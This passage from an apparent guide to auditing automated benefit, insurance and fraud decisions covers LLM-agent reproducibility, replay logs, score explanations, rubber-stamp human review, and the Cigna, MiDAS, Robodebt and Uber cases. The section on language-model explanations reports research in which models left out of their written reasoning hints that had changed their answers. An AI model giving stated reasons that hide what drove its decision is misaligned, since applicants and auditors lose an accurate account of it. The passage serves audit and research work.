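These figures are less reassuring than they look. With three possible verdicts and five runs, the most common verdict must appear at least twice, so the lowest possible score is 40%. The single agent gave more than one verdict on 13 of the 32 invented cases, and the five agents did so on 25.

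A system can also repeat its decisions consistently without distinguishing between applicants. The single agent's usual verdict was "approve" for all 32 real applications, including 12 that the old credit model had denied. At temperature zero, it still approved everyone and repeated its full text exactly every time, so an auditor who reported only the match rate would give it a perfect score. With five agents, the usual verdict was "deny" for 17 applicants and "refer" for 15, so the arrangement of the agents changed the decisions. A re-run must therefore use the whole original chain of agents, even if the model is the same.

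Han's tests used few cases and a weak model. Adding agents also added calls and changed what information each agent received, so the results don't show which of these changes caused the instability. They are good evidence that a chain of agents can be less repeatable than a single agent, but they don't show how much less repeatable a bank's system would be.

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) examined the steps leading to each decision as well as the decision itself. The study analysed 2,957 recorded runs of two synthetic tasks with 50 cases each: assessing alerts about suspicious transactions and handling faulty financial data. It covered 12 configurations, each pairing one model with one task. Models on local machines ran each case eight times, and hosted models ran each case three times.

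When Claude Sonnet 4 processed each case in the faulty data three times, all three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one recorded a call to the tool that passes a case to a human. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, instead repeated its sequence of tools more often (92% of the transaction cases) than its decision (86%).

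Khatchadourian counted a case as repeated only if every run agreed, so more runs made the test harder. A system that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will be unanimous in 73% of cases after three runs (0.9³ + 0.1³), but in only 43% after eight. The hosted models had an easier test than the local ones because they were run fewer times.

When the software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default. The logs don't distinguish these defaults from real decisions, so some of the "repeated decisions" may be cases where the software repeatedly failed to read the answer. The logs also didn't consistently record the agents' tool calls or the results.

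A follow-up, Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* (2026), kept those details for two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. On average, 94% to 95% of a case's runs reached its most common decision, but only 45% to 52% followed its most common path when the requests and results also had to match. In one case, all three runs used the same tools in the same order and decided to escalate. But one run searched the history of earlier fixes with a different phrase and found nothing, while the other two found an entry covering 50 similar cases. If the invented agency's system did this, re-running an application could produce the same refusal based on different evidence.

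### Replaying stored responses

A language model may respond differently to the same request, so an operator can store its responses and reuse them. During the original decision, the software saves each response under a hash of the complete request. To replay the decision, it runs the rest of the program again. Whenever the program sends a request to the model or a tool, the software calculates the hash and returns the stored response without running the model or tool.

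Nakajima describes two ways to re-run a past decision. In strict replay, the software compares each new event with the original log and stops at the first difference. In permissive replay, a request that has no stored response goes to the model as a new call. Permissive replay is convenient for developers who have edited a prompt, but an auditor should insist on strict replay, because a permissive result may mix old answers with new ones.

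A successful strict replay shows that the operator's own program produces the recorded outcome when given those responses. If the program had misread the model's answer or filled in a default, as Khatchadourian's software sometimes did, an auditor could use the replay to find the exact step. The replay can also settle a dispute about which documents the model received.

Replay doesn't show what the model would usually do. If the model once labelled a letter "insufficient" by chance but would label it "sufficient" in 99 of 100 fresh runs, the replay will return "insufficient" every time. Nakajima claims repeatability only for replaying an existing log, not for running the agent again.

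A clean comparison doesn't prove that the log is complete, and neither does an intact hash chain. When Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs for *DFAH-Bench*, the records still agreed perfectly with each other. Only a separate record, made by the software that carried out the calls, exposed all 48 deletions.

The auditor can also rerun the model with the stored tool responses. This shows how much the model's output varies when the facts stay the same. However, the model may make a tool call it didn't make originally, which will have no stored response. The auditor needs a rule for this before starting, and the safest is to stop the run and count it separately.

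### Re-running the sample

The auditor first decides what counts as the same output. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) suggests comparing only the properties that later steps in the process use. For a benefits decision, these might be the outcome, the amount, the start date and the legal ground for a refusal, but not the wording of a summary. The auditor should fix these properties, like the audit criteria, before seeing any results.

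Suppose the auditor re-runs the 500 automatic refusals in the sample. In 20 of them, the stored inputs are incomplete and the system can't run. Of the other 480, 444 give the same output, a match rate of 92.5%. The report should also include the 20. The match rate for all 500 would be 88.8% if none of the 20 matched and 92.8% if all of them did.

To find the cause of each of the 36 mismatches, the auditor changes one thing at a time and reruns the case. In *DNative-Twin*, Pang, Xie and colleagues (2026) sort differences between runs into changes in the data, the configuration, the tools or the intended design of the system, and variation that remains when everything else is fixed. A mismatch can have several causes. For the invented agency, the result might look like this.

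| Cause | Files | How the auditor found it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had corrected the applicant's data since the decision | 14 | The original data restored the match |
| The auditor had used the wrong version or threshold | 9 | The version in the governance log restored the match |
| An outside database now gave a different answer | 6 | The stored answer restored the match |
| The language model's answer varied | 4 | The original output recurred in some of the repeated runs |
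| Unexplained | 3 | Nothing restored the match |

With the right data, version and database answers, 473 of the 480 cases match, or 98.5%. The auditor should report both rates, because the lower one reflects how hard it is to reconstruct a decision from the agency's archive and the higher one reflects how well the system's behaviour fits its records. The three unexplained files need the most attention, because they could be the result of an unlogged change or an altered record. Each sampled refusal represents 30, so there may be around 90 such cases in the year, though an estimate from three files is very rough.

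Auditors must be able to classify a difference as "unexplained". In one of Pang and colleagues' tests, a tool had failed to respond in 40 cases, but the recorded steps showed no sign of the failures. A detector that compared only those steps classified all 40 differences as harmless.

If a system's answers vary, an auditor learns little from re-running a case once. The auditor should run each such case the same large number of times and report how often the original output recurs. If a refusal recurs in 31 of 50 runs, the rate is 62%, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 75%. The refusal may still be correct, but the agency can't defend it by claiming that the system reliably produces it. If the original output never recurs in 50 runs, its true rate under the test conditions is probably below 6%. It is more likely that the auditor hasn't restored the old conditions than that the original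 output was a rare result.

Some of the cases that matched the first time also need repeating, because a single match may be luck. In Han's tests of Claude Opus 5, one of the 32 cases got a different verdict in one of its 30 runs, a referral instead of a clear approval of credit. If the true rate for that case is one in 30, three repeats would miss the change about 90% of the time. The auditor should also spread the runs over busy and quiet periods, because 50 runs on an idle server might all match even if the answers would vary under live traffic.

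### When reproduction is impossible

Sometimes the vendor has retired the model, or the agency has deleted the old version. The auditor then can't confirm that the approved system produced the recorded outputs, or that it followed its specification. This is a finding about the operator's control of its system, not evidence that any particular refusal was right or wrong.

Much of the audit can continue without the old software. A qualified reviewer can decide a case again from the application and supporting documents, and the auditor can calculate selection rates from the recorded outcomes. Individual decisions are harder to explain, because reasons drawn from a later version explain only that version's decision. In case 2270, they would explain a referral, although the applicant had received a denial.

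A later version of the system can still help if the auditor first runs it on past cases whose original outputs are on record and reports how often the outputs match, separately for clear cases and for those near a threshold. If they match in 99% of the clear cases but only 70% of the close ones, the auditor may be able to use the later version to find clear cases with suspicious records, but not to settle a dispute about someone who missed the threshold by two points.

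Auditors should report why reproduction failed, as they must under the Digital Services Act when they can't reach the required level of assurance. An agency that deleted its own software could have kept it, while one whose vendor withdrew a model may have had no way to keep it but still chose to rely on a model it couldn't archive. Han argues that an operator in the second position should either run a model on its own machines or limit what the hosted one decides. Running its own model would cost the hypothetical agency money and might reduce accuracy, so it may be more practical for many agencies to have the hosted model summarise medical letters while staff decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

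## Finding the reasons and checking the human part

Re-running the agency's system can confirm that it refused an applicant but may not show why. The auditor still has to work out which facts determined the outcome and, if staff signed the decision, whether anyone weighed those facts.

### What counts as a reason

The reason an operator gives a person for a decision may differ from what produced it. In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, and his insurer, Cigna, refused to pay. ProPublica, which investigated the company with The Capitol Forum in 2023, reports that Cigna told him in a letter that the test was not "medically necessary". But the refusal came from a system called PxDx, which flags any claim whose procedure doesn't match the diagnosis, according to a list Cigna drew up. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor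 gave another reason, that he had no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would normally require a test. An outside reviewer later found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

In a system of fixed rules like this one, the reason for a decision is the rule that applied together with the facts that triggered it. An auditor can usually read both from the decision record, but a decision may have more than one reason. Suppose the invented agency requires a monthly income below £1,200 and 12 months' residence, and an applicant has £1,250 and 8 months. Software that checks income first and stops at the first failed rule will record only the income. If that figure turns out to be wrong, correcting it won't change the refusal, so the auditor should run every rule and list all the failures.

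The governance log should record why the operator has the rule. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. According to ProPublica, the company estimated in a presentation that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. An auditor who read only the case files would have found a mismatch between two codes, but not the estimated savings.

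### Explaining a score

A statistical model has no single rule to point to, because every input moves the score a little. Suppose the invented agency refuses anyone who scores below 400 on this formula:

score = 640 − 0.1 × monthly income − 0.025 × savings

One applicant earns £1,100 a month and has £6,000 in savings, so she scores 640 − 110 − 150 = 380.

Feature attribution divides the gap between an applicant's score and a comparison score among the inputs. Suppose an applicant earns £1,100, has £6,000 in savings and scores 620, while the average applicant earns £900, has £2,000 in savings and scores 500. If the model adds 0.1 points for each pound of income and 0.025 for each pound of savings, her income accounts for 20 of the 120 points between them and her savings for 100, so savings look like the main reason. If the auditor instead compares her with pensioners, who on average earn £500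 and have £5,000 in savings, her income accounts for 60 points and her savings for 25. Both calculations are correct, so an attribution means little unless the auditor states the comparison group.

Counterfactual explanation instead looks for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. The applicant needed 20 more points, and would have had them with £200 less income or £800 less in savings. The income change is smaller in pounds, but the savings change is smaller as a percentage (13% against 18%), so the auditor has to choose how to measure "smallest". Measured in pounds, the counterfactual points to income, whereas attribution against the average applicant pointed to savings.

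Attribution gets harder when one input's effect depends on another. Suppose another model deducts 120 points only from applicants who have over £5,000 in savings and have also moved home recently. Changing either fact restores all 120 points, so a method that changes one input at a time assigns 120 to each, or 240 in total. Shapley values, a common method from game theory, average each fact's effect over every order in which the two could be added, and assign 60 to each. Those figures add up to the 120 points deducted, but an applicant who read them might conclude that lower savings would have gained her only 60 points.

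Two models can also agree on the outcome and differ on the reasons. People with higher incomes often have more savings, so the training data may not settle how much each should count. Suppose a second model is right equally often in tests and uses this formula:

score = 740 − 0.3 × monthly income − 0.005 × savings

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's score | 380 | 380 |
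| Points lost to income, against the average applicant | 20 | 60 |
| Points lost to savings, against the average applicant | 100 | 20 |
| Drop in monthly income that would reverse the refusal | £200 | £67 |
| Drop in savings that would reverse the refusal | £800 | £4,000 |

If the agency told her that £800 less in savings would be enough and then switched to the second model, she would score 384 and be refused again. The explanation therefore has to come from the original model, even if a substitute produces the same decision.

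*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a similar position in EU law. A February 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice requires an operator to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. An operator that wants to protect a trade secret must submit its claim to the competent authority or court, and can't simply refuse to answer.

For an audit, the counterfactual is often more useful than attribution because it shows which data errors would change the decision if corrected. If the agency had overstated this applicant's income by £250, correcting the figure would reverse the refusal under either model. If it had overstated her savings by £1,000, the correction would reverse only the first model's refusal. Attribution is better for spotting patterns, such as one input dominating thousands of refusals. Neither method can show that income or savings should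 affect the decision.

### What a language model writes about its decision

A language model can explain its answer fluently, but it generates the explanation the same way as the rest of its output, and the stated reason may not be what determined the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers, and selected the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

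Newer models have replaced both, and planted hints in exam questions are quite different from a benefits claim, so the percentages won't carry over. The result is still good evidence that a model can leave out something that changed its answer. In Khatchadourian's 2026 tests of newer models, separate runs sometimes reached the same decision after finding different evidence, which is a further difficulty for anyone who asks the model again later.

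The auditor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. Suppose the invented agency's model labels a medical letter "insufficient", gives the missing date as the reason, and returns the same label in 45 of 50 re-runs. The auditor adds a date, and the label is still "insufficient" in 44 of 50. The auditor then restores the original letter, removes the name of the private clinic that issued it, and the count falls to 12. The clinic's name clearly affected the label, although it never appeared in the model's stated reasons.

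The missing date is harder to judge. If the letter was also unsigned, either defect might have been enough for a refusal, as with the applicant who failed two rules. The auditor should therefore correct both together before calling the stated reason false. Edits can also make a letter read oddly. The test also requires the original model. Without it, the auditor should record the model's explanation as what the agency told the applicant, not as the cause of the refusal.

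### Testing whether a person decided

Staff at the hypothetical agency received 5,000 of its decisions. Suppose the system attached a recommendation to each one. Auditors could then use the logs to run four checks, each with a limitation.

| What the auditor checks | What would suggest a rubber stamp | What the check can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening a case to signing it | A few seconds for cases that turn on several documents | Whether the reviewer was reading, since an unattended screen also adds time; some cases really are quick |
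| Share of recommendations overridden | Almost none, month after month | Whether staff were careless or the system was accurate |
| Documents opened before signing | Nobody opened the document that mattered | Whether the reviewer understood it, or had seen the same facts in a summary |
| Permissions, instructions and targets | Staff can't change the result, or need a manager's approval to do so | Whether staff with the power would have used it |

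Override rates are the easiest to misread. A 3% rate could mean that staff carefully checked a system that is right 97% of the time, or that they missed most of its errors. Suppose staff overrode 150 of the 5,000 recommendations, and 8% of staff decisions in the audit sample were wrong. That suggests about 400 errors remained after staff review. If all 150 overrides were right, the system made about 550 wrong recommendations and staff caught about 27% of them. Allowing for sampling error alone, that share could be between about 20% and 41%. If some of the overrides were mistakes, staff caught even fewer.

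The override rate is informative only after someone has decided a sample of the cases again. The auditor should also read the overrides themselves, because staff may have a respectable override rate from changing only spelling mistakes and start dates, without questioning a single refusal.

An auditor can also use a faulty release to test whether staff check the system's recommendations. If a new version began producing more bad recommendations in July, staff who were checking them should have overridden more of them soon afterwards. A flat override rate would suggest that staff weren't checking, or that they couldn't see the fault from the evidence on their screens. Interviews and a look at those screens can help the auditor work out which explanation is right.

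### Cigna's doctors and Australia's aged-care assessors

The best-known figures on review time come from Cigna. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported from internal documents that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used its PxDx system to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The company sent its doctors monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had handled.

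At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours to review. Even if the doctors had spent all of that time on five-minute reviews and none on the other claims, they could have reviewed only 1,200 claims that way, or 0.4%. If the average is right, they could have properly read hardly anyone's medical record.

Cigna calls the 1.2 seconds inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit that patients brought in California. The company says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It also describes PxDx as a way to speed up approvals. The two sides disagree about what a review has to include and how long it took. Two codes and a policy may be enough to apply Cigna's list, but they wouldn't have included the blood test result that vindicated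 van Terheyden.

Cigna also argues that PxDx identified claims the company had a right to deny, but the patients' remaining case is about procedure rather than whether the denials were correct. They argue that Cigna had promised, and California law required, that a doctor decide each claim. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their legal claim for benefits under their health plans but let two others proceed, for breach of fiduciary duty and under California's unfair competition law. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients can rarely tell which system handled a claim, so the decision record should name the system.

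The courts have not yet settled the facts. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed to argue from October 2026 to March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action, and the court had set the trial for November 2027. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut.

In Australia, the problem was that assessors had no power to override the tool that works out how much government-funded care an older person should get at home. If an assessor spent two hours with someone and read every medical report, time per case and documents opened would both look excellent in an audit, even if the assessor was convinced that the result was wrong and could not change it. The override rate would be zero only because the software did not allow overrides. An auditor should therefore check first whether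 assessors have permission to change the result, since the other three measures mean little if they don't.

The Dutch data protection authority takes a similar view in draft guidance from March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the draft requires human reviewers to have real authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when a case warrants it.

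### The law on solely automated decisions

Whether a person really decided can also determine which law applies. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone and are based "solely" on automated processing. Rijo lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person affected has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the operator must at least let that person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use health data, ethnicity or other sensitive information.

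An operator can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "approve". EU data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token review. The Court of Justice extended the rule in 2023, holding in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that a bureau's score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender's override log could therefore be evidence about the bureau's legal position as well as the lender's.

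Uber received the largest penalty so far under Article 22. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, summarises the decision in its October 2026 notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about this. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. According to the notice, Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed.

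CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated in the case, gives the central finding in *Automated decisions* (2026) as a "complete absence of human intervention". An auditor can establish this more easily than a superficial review, because they only need to find that no human acted between the flag and the suspension. The authority also counted temporary suspensions as decisions, since a suspended driver couldn't earn money through the platform. The same reasoning weakens any argument that HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions were too temporary to count.

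Uber contests part of the facts. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. But according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, Uber told another outlet that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through software alone. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the authority hasn't published a total for the drivers affected. A log entry for each deactivation, with the name of whoever approved it, would settle how many drivers were affected and whether software alone had deactivated any of them permanently.

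The EU rule may loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that the proposal would let an operator decide by software alone even where a human could have made the decision. The authorities are still enforcing the existing rule, and the European Data Protection Board plans an action on recruitment in 2027.

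The UK has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have generally allowed significant automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, an operator must tell people about such a decision and let them comment on it, challenge it and have a human step in. In *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), the law firm Mills & Reeve notes that UK operators can now rely on their own legitimate interests as a legal basis, which EU operators can't. The firm adds that Uber's process might still have been illegal in the UK.

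These safeguards don't apply where human involvement was meaningful. If the hypothetical agency's staff approved their 5,000 cases without meaningful review, the agency owed those applicants the safeguards and may never have offered them.

Applicants whose cases staff did consider may have another protection. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that a public authority's existing duty to inform itself before deciding should extend to the software it relies on. An official who relies heavily on a recommendation would then need to know whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made, so a challenge on this ground would be hard to win. But the proposed duty also gives the auditor a reason to check the governance log for what the agency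 had told its staff about how often the system was wrong.

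## Judging whether a past decision was wrong

Access logs can show whether staff opened a file, but a qualified reviewer has to decide the case again to find out whether the decision was right. The number of errors the reviewer finds depends on the standard used. In 2017, authorities in Michigan and Australia reviewed decisions that treated people's earnings as if they had come in evenly over a longer period. Michigan's unemployment agency generally reversed such decisions, while Australia's acting Ombudsman was satisfied that the resulting debts were accurate.

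### Fixing the standard

Before anyone opens a file, the auditor should write down which law, policy and facts the reviewers will use.

Reviewers should normally apply the statute in force on the date of the decision. If parliament has since cut a residence requirement from 12 months to 6, a refusal under the old rule remains correct. A later court ruling on an unchanged statute usually does apply to past decisions, because it settles what the statute meant all along. Reviewers should also follow the agency's policy of the time, unless it contradicts the law. If they followed a policy that contradicted the law, they would only be checking whether staff obeyed instructions.

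Choosing which facts to judge a decision by is harder. Suppose the invented agency refused a woman in March because a tax file put her monthly income at £1,250, above the limit of £1,200. In May she found payslips proving that she had earned £1,100 in March. The refusal was correct on the facts the agency held but wrong on the facts known now. Reviewers should record both answers so that, across many cases, they can measure how well the agency used its evidence and how many people went without money they were entitled to.

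The standard also has to cover missing evidence. An applicant usually has to show that she qualifies, but an agency that accuses her of fraud has to prove it. The same gap in a file can therefore justify a refusal and undermine a fraud finding. Reviewers need a third verdict, "unsupported", for decisions that the evidence neither confirms nor disproves. Where the law gives officials a choice, reviewers should ask whether a reasonable official could have made the original decision, even if the reviewers themselves would have decided differently.

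### Two reviewers and a tie-breaker

A reviewer who knows that the agency refused an applicant may look for reasons to agree. The auditor should therefore remove from the file the original outcome, the score and any letter that reveals either. A batch of only refusals would also reveal the outcome, so the invented agency's auditor mixes the 500 automatic refusals with the 300 approvals and 200 staff decisions in the sample.

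Two reviewers decide each file separately, and a third decides the files on which they disagree. At an hour per file, the first two need 2,000 hours for the whole sample. If that is too much, the auditor can give a second reviewer only a random part of the sample, which still shows how often reviewers disagree.

Suppose the two reviewers reach these verdicts on the 500 refusals. A refusal counts as wrong if the reviewer would have granted the benefit.

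| | Reviewer B: wrong | Reviewer B: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: wrong | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Reviewer A: correct | 15 | 420 | 435 |
| Total | 60 | 440 | 500 |

They agree on 465 files, or 93%. But both consider most refusals correct, so they would often agree even if they assigned their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

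Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Reviewer A calls 13% of refusals wrong and Reviewer B 12%, so pₑ is 0.13 × 0.12 + 0.87 × 0.88, or 0.781. Kappa is then (0.93 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or 0.68. A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

Many researchers would call a kappa of 0.68 substantial agreement, but the first two reviewers agreed on only 45 of the 80 refusals that at least one of them called wrong. The error rate could be anywhere from 9% to 16%, depending on how the third reviewer decides the other 35. If the third reviewer finds 15 of those wrong, the total is 60 wrong refusals, or 12%.

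Kappa also tends to fall when errors are rare. If both reviewers had called the same 5 refusals wrong, and Reviewer A had called another 18 wrong and Reviewer B a different 17, they would still have agreed on 93% of files, but kappa would be only 0.19. The auditor should therefore publish the whole table. Frequent disagreement often means the standard is unclear, in which case the auditor should rewrite it and have the reviewers start again. High agreement doesn't prove the reviewers are right, since both may have learned the same mistake from the same manual.

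Once the verdicts are final, the auditor reveals the original decisions, and the reviewers record three things about each error:

- Its type, such as a wrong outcome, a wrong amount, or a correct outcome for the wrong reason.
- Its cause, such as an old tax file or a faulty threshold. The auditor can then search for other decisions with the same fault.
- Its severity, in money and time. A payment that is £5 short and a refusal that leaves someone without income for six months each count as one error in the error rate.

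### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a $47 million computer system, MiDAS, to identify fraud and impose penalties. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. The agency stopped using MiDAS alone to decide fraud cases in August 2015. After pressure from Congressman Sander Levin, the agency reviewed a first batch of 22,427 automated findings and overturned 93% of them, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016).

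Levin asked the state to check the rest. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) announced a review of cases that the computer had flagged but in which staff later took part and contacted the claimant. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results, which cover 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

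| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The agency's May 2017 progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, gives the most detailed account of what went wrong. By then, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the findings with staff involvement and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. The last column of this table distinguishes facts held at the time from facts known now.

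| Reason for reversal | Share of the 6,872 | Wrong on the facts held at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | Yes, if the average was the only proof |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% | No, unless the agency should have asked for it earlier |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | No, unless the agency should have waited |
| There was no overpayment | 5% | Probably |
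| The appeals system sent the case back | 0.5% | Unclear |

Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Her employer reports only the quarterly total. Averaging that total gives $500 for every week, so she appears to have worked while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed averaging as a way to establish that someone had worked. The Michigan agency then reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often didn't.

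If the agency had excluded the two groups with new or late information and counted only errors on the facts it held at the time, its reversal rate would have been about 37% instead of 47.5%. But this would have been generous to the agency, which had accused people of fraud before hearing from them.

Many of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had still received too much money. A fraud finding requires both an overpayment and an intention to deceive, so someone who misunderstands which week's wages to report may owe money back without having committed fraud. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of the reversals were of this kind. The 70% is therefore the share of fraud findings that the agency couldn't uphold, not the share of people who owed nothing.

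The agency's explanation is hard to reconcile with its own figures from May. Without weekly wages, it couldn't show that someone had worked during a week of benefits, so it couldn't use averaged wages to prove an overpayment. The May figures cover only some of the reversals, and the others may have involved clearer overpayments. But "unsupported" would have been a more accurate verdict than "overpaid by mistake" for cases that rested on averaged wages alone.

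### Why the Michigan rates differ

The 93% reversal rate describes only the first tranche. If all the findings in that tranche were among the 40,195 that the computer made alone, the agency reversed only about 75% of the remaining 17,768 computer-only findings. The 75% is rough because the agency's count of each class of finding changed during the review. Applying the 93% rate to all 62,784 findings would have predicted about 58,400 reversals, about 14,300 more than there were.

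The error rate was 85% for findings made without staff involvement and 44% for findings made with it. The cases that reached investigators may have had stronger evidence to begin with, so the difference doesn't show that investigators halved the error rate. The 44% rate is better evidence that human involvement didn't make the findings reliable. The combined rate of 70% depends on the number of cases in each group, and would have been 64.5% if the groups had been equal in size.

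The agency also reported that administrative law judges had reversed or modified its decisions in 41% of cases in the year to September 2016. That figure covers all types of cases, not just fraud. The people involved had chosen to appeal and often presented facts at the hearing that the agency had never seen, whereas the review covered only fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The 41% therefore doesn't show that the judges were more lenient towards the agency than its own reviewers were, or that the 70% was too high.

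These percentages don't measure how much fraud MiDAS missed, because the review covered only cases where the agency had found fraud. The reviewers therefore knew the original result in every case. They also worked for the agency that had produced that result, which may have made them defensive, although political pressure could have pushed them towards reversing findings.

### When the rule itself is unlawful

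Australia's Robodebt scheme also used averaging. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings that people on income support declared each fortnight with the totals that employers reported to the tax office. If someone didn't respond or couldn't explain a difference, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period. For a person who earned A$13,000 in a full year, it would assign A$500 to each of the 26 fortnights, even if she had earned all of it before claiming income support. The department then used these averages to demand repayment.

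After many complaints, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the business rules behind the software. In *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017) was satisfied that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". He recognised that averaging overstated some debts. The scheme resumed after he recommended clearer letters and more help for people who had trouble finding old payslips.

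He also rejected a widespread claim that the scheme had an error rate of 20%. About 20% of the people contacted turned out to have no debt, but they had received a request for information, not a final decision. The correction was fair, but it doesn't show that the other 80% owed what the department claimed.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the department's use of income averaging was inaccurate and didn't comply with the Social Security Act 1991. The Act based entitlement on income in particular fortnights, so a yearly average couldn't establish a debt without further evidence. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department's own pilot had suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because of averaging. The government repaid A$746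 million to about 381,000 people.

The Ombudsman's choice of facts made the problem harder to see. Under the old manual process, staff could require employers to supply earnings records. Under Robodebt, the department stopped using this power and left people to find the evidence themselves. The debts could therefore be "accurate" on the information available partly because the department had stopped collecting better information. An auditor who obtained payslips for a random sample of debts could have measured the errors directly.

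Officials also misled the Ombudsman. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, recounts the Royal Commission's finding that an official at a meeting in January 2017 failed to mention legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The Royal Commission also found that the Ombudsman later received the advice with the false explanation that the scheme had changed since 2014. The National Anti-Corruption Commission itself found that the official had intentionally misled him. This excuses part of his conclusion, but the statute was public, and an auditor can ask an independent lawyer whether a rule complies with it.

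Two reviewers who followed the department's rules could have agreed on every Robodebt file without noticing that income averaging was unlawful, so a lawyer should check the rules before the reviewers start. The Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) recommended opening the business rules of automated systems to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit such systems for technical quality, fairness, bias and usability. That list doesn't mention lawfulness, although Robodebt's basic defect was that it was unlawful.

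### Using a language model to review more files

A language model can read all 15,000 automatic refusals, which two reviewers can't. An auditor could give it the same evidence and standard and have it flag the refusals that look wrong. Counting the flags would give a poor estimate of the number of wrong refusals, because the model makes mistakes too. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to correct such an estimate with a small set of human answers, without assuming anything about how the model works. The paper demonstrates the method on scientific and census data rather than legal files, but *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes using it to correct simulated survey answers.

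For an error rate, the formula, as *PERRY* (2025) gives it for averages in general, is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

Here f is 1 if the model flags a refusal as wrong and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is the same for the human verdict. N is the number of files that only the model has read, and n is the number of randomly chosen files that both the model and the reviewers have read. The first part is the rate of wrong refusals according to the model, and the second is the average difference between the model's verdicts and the reviewers'.

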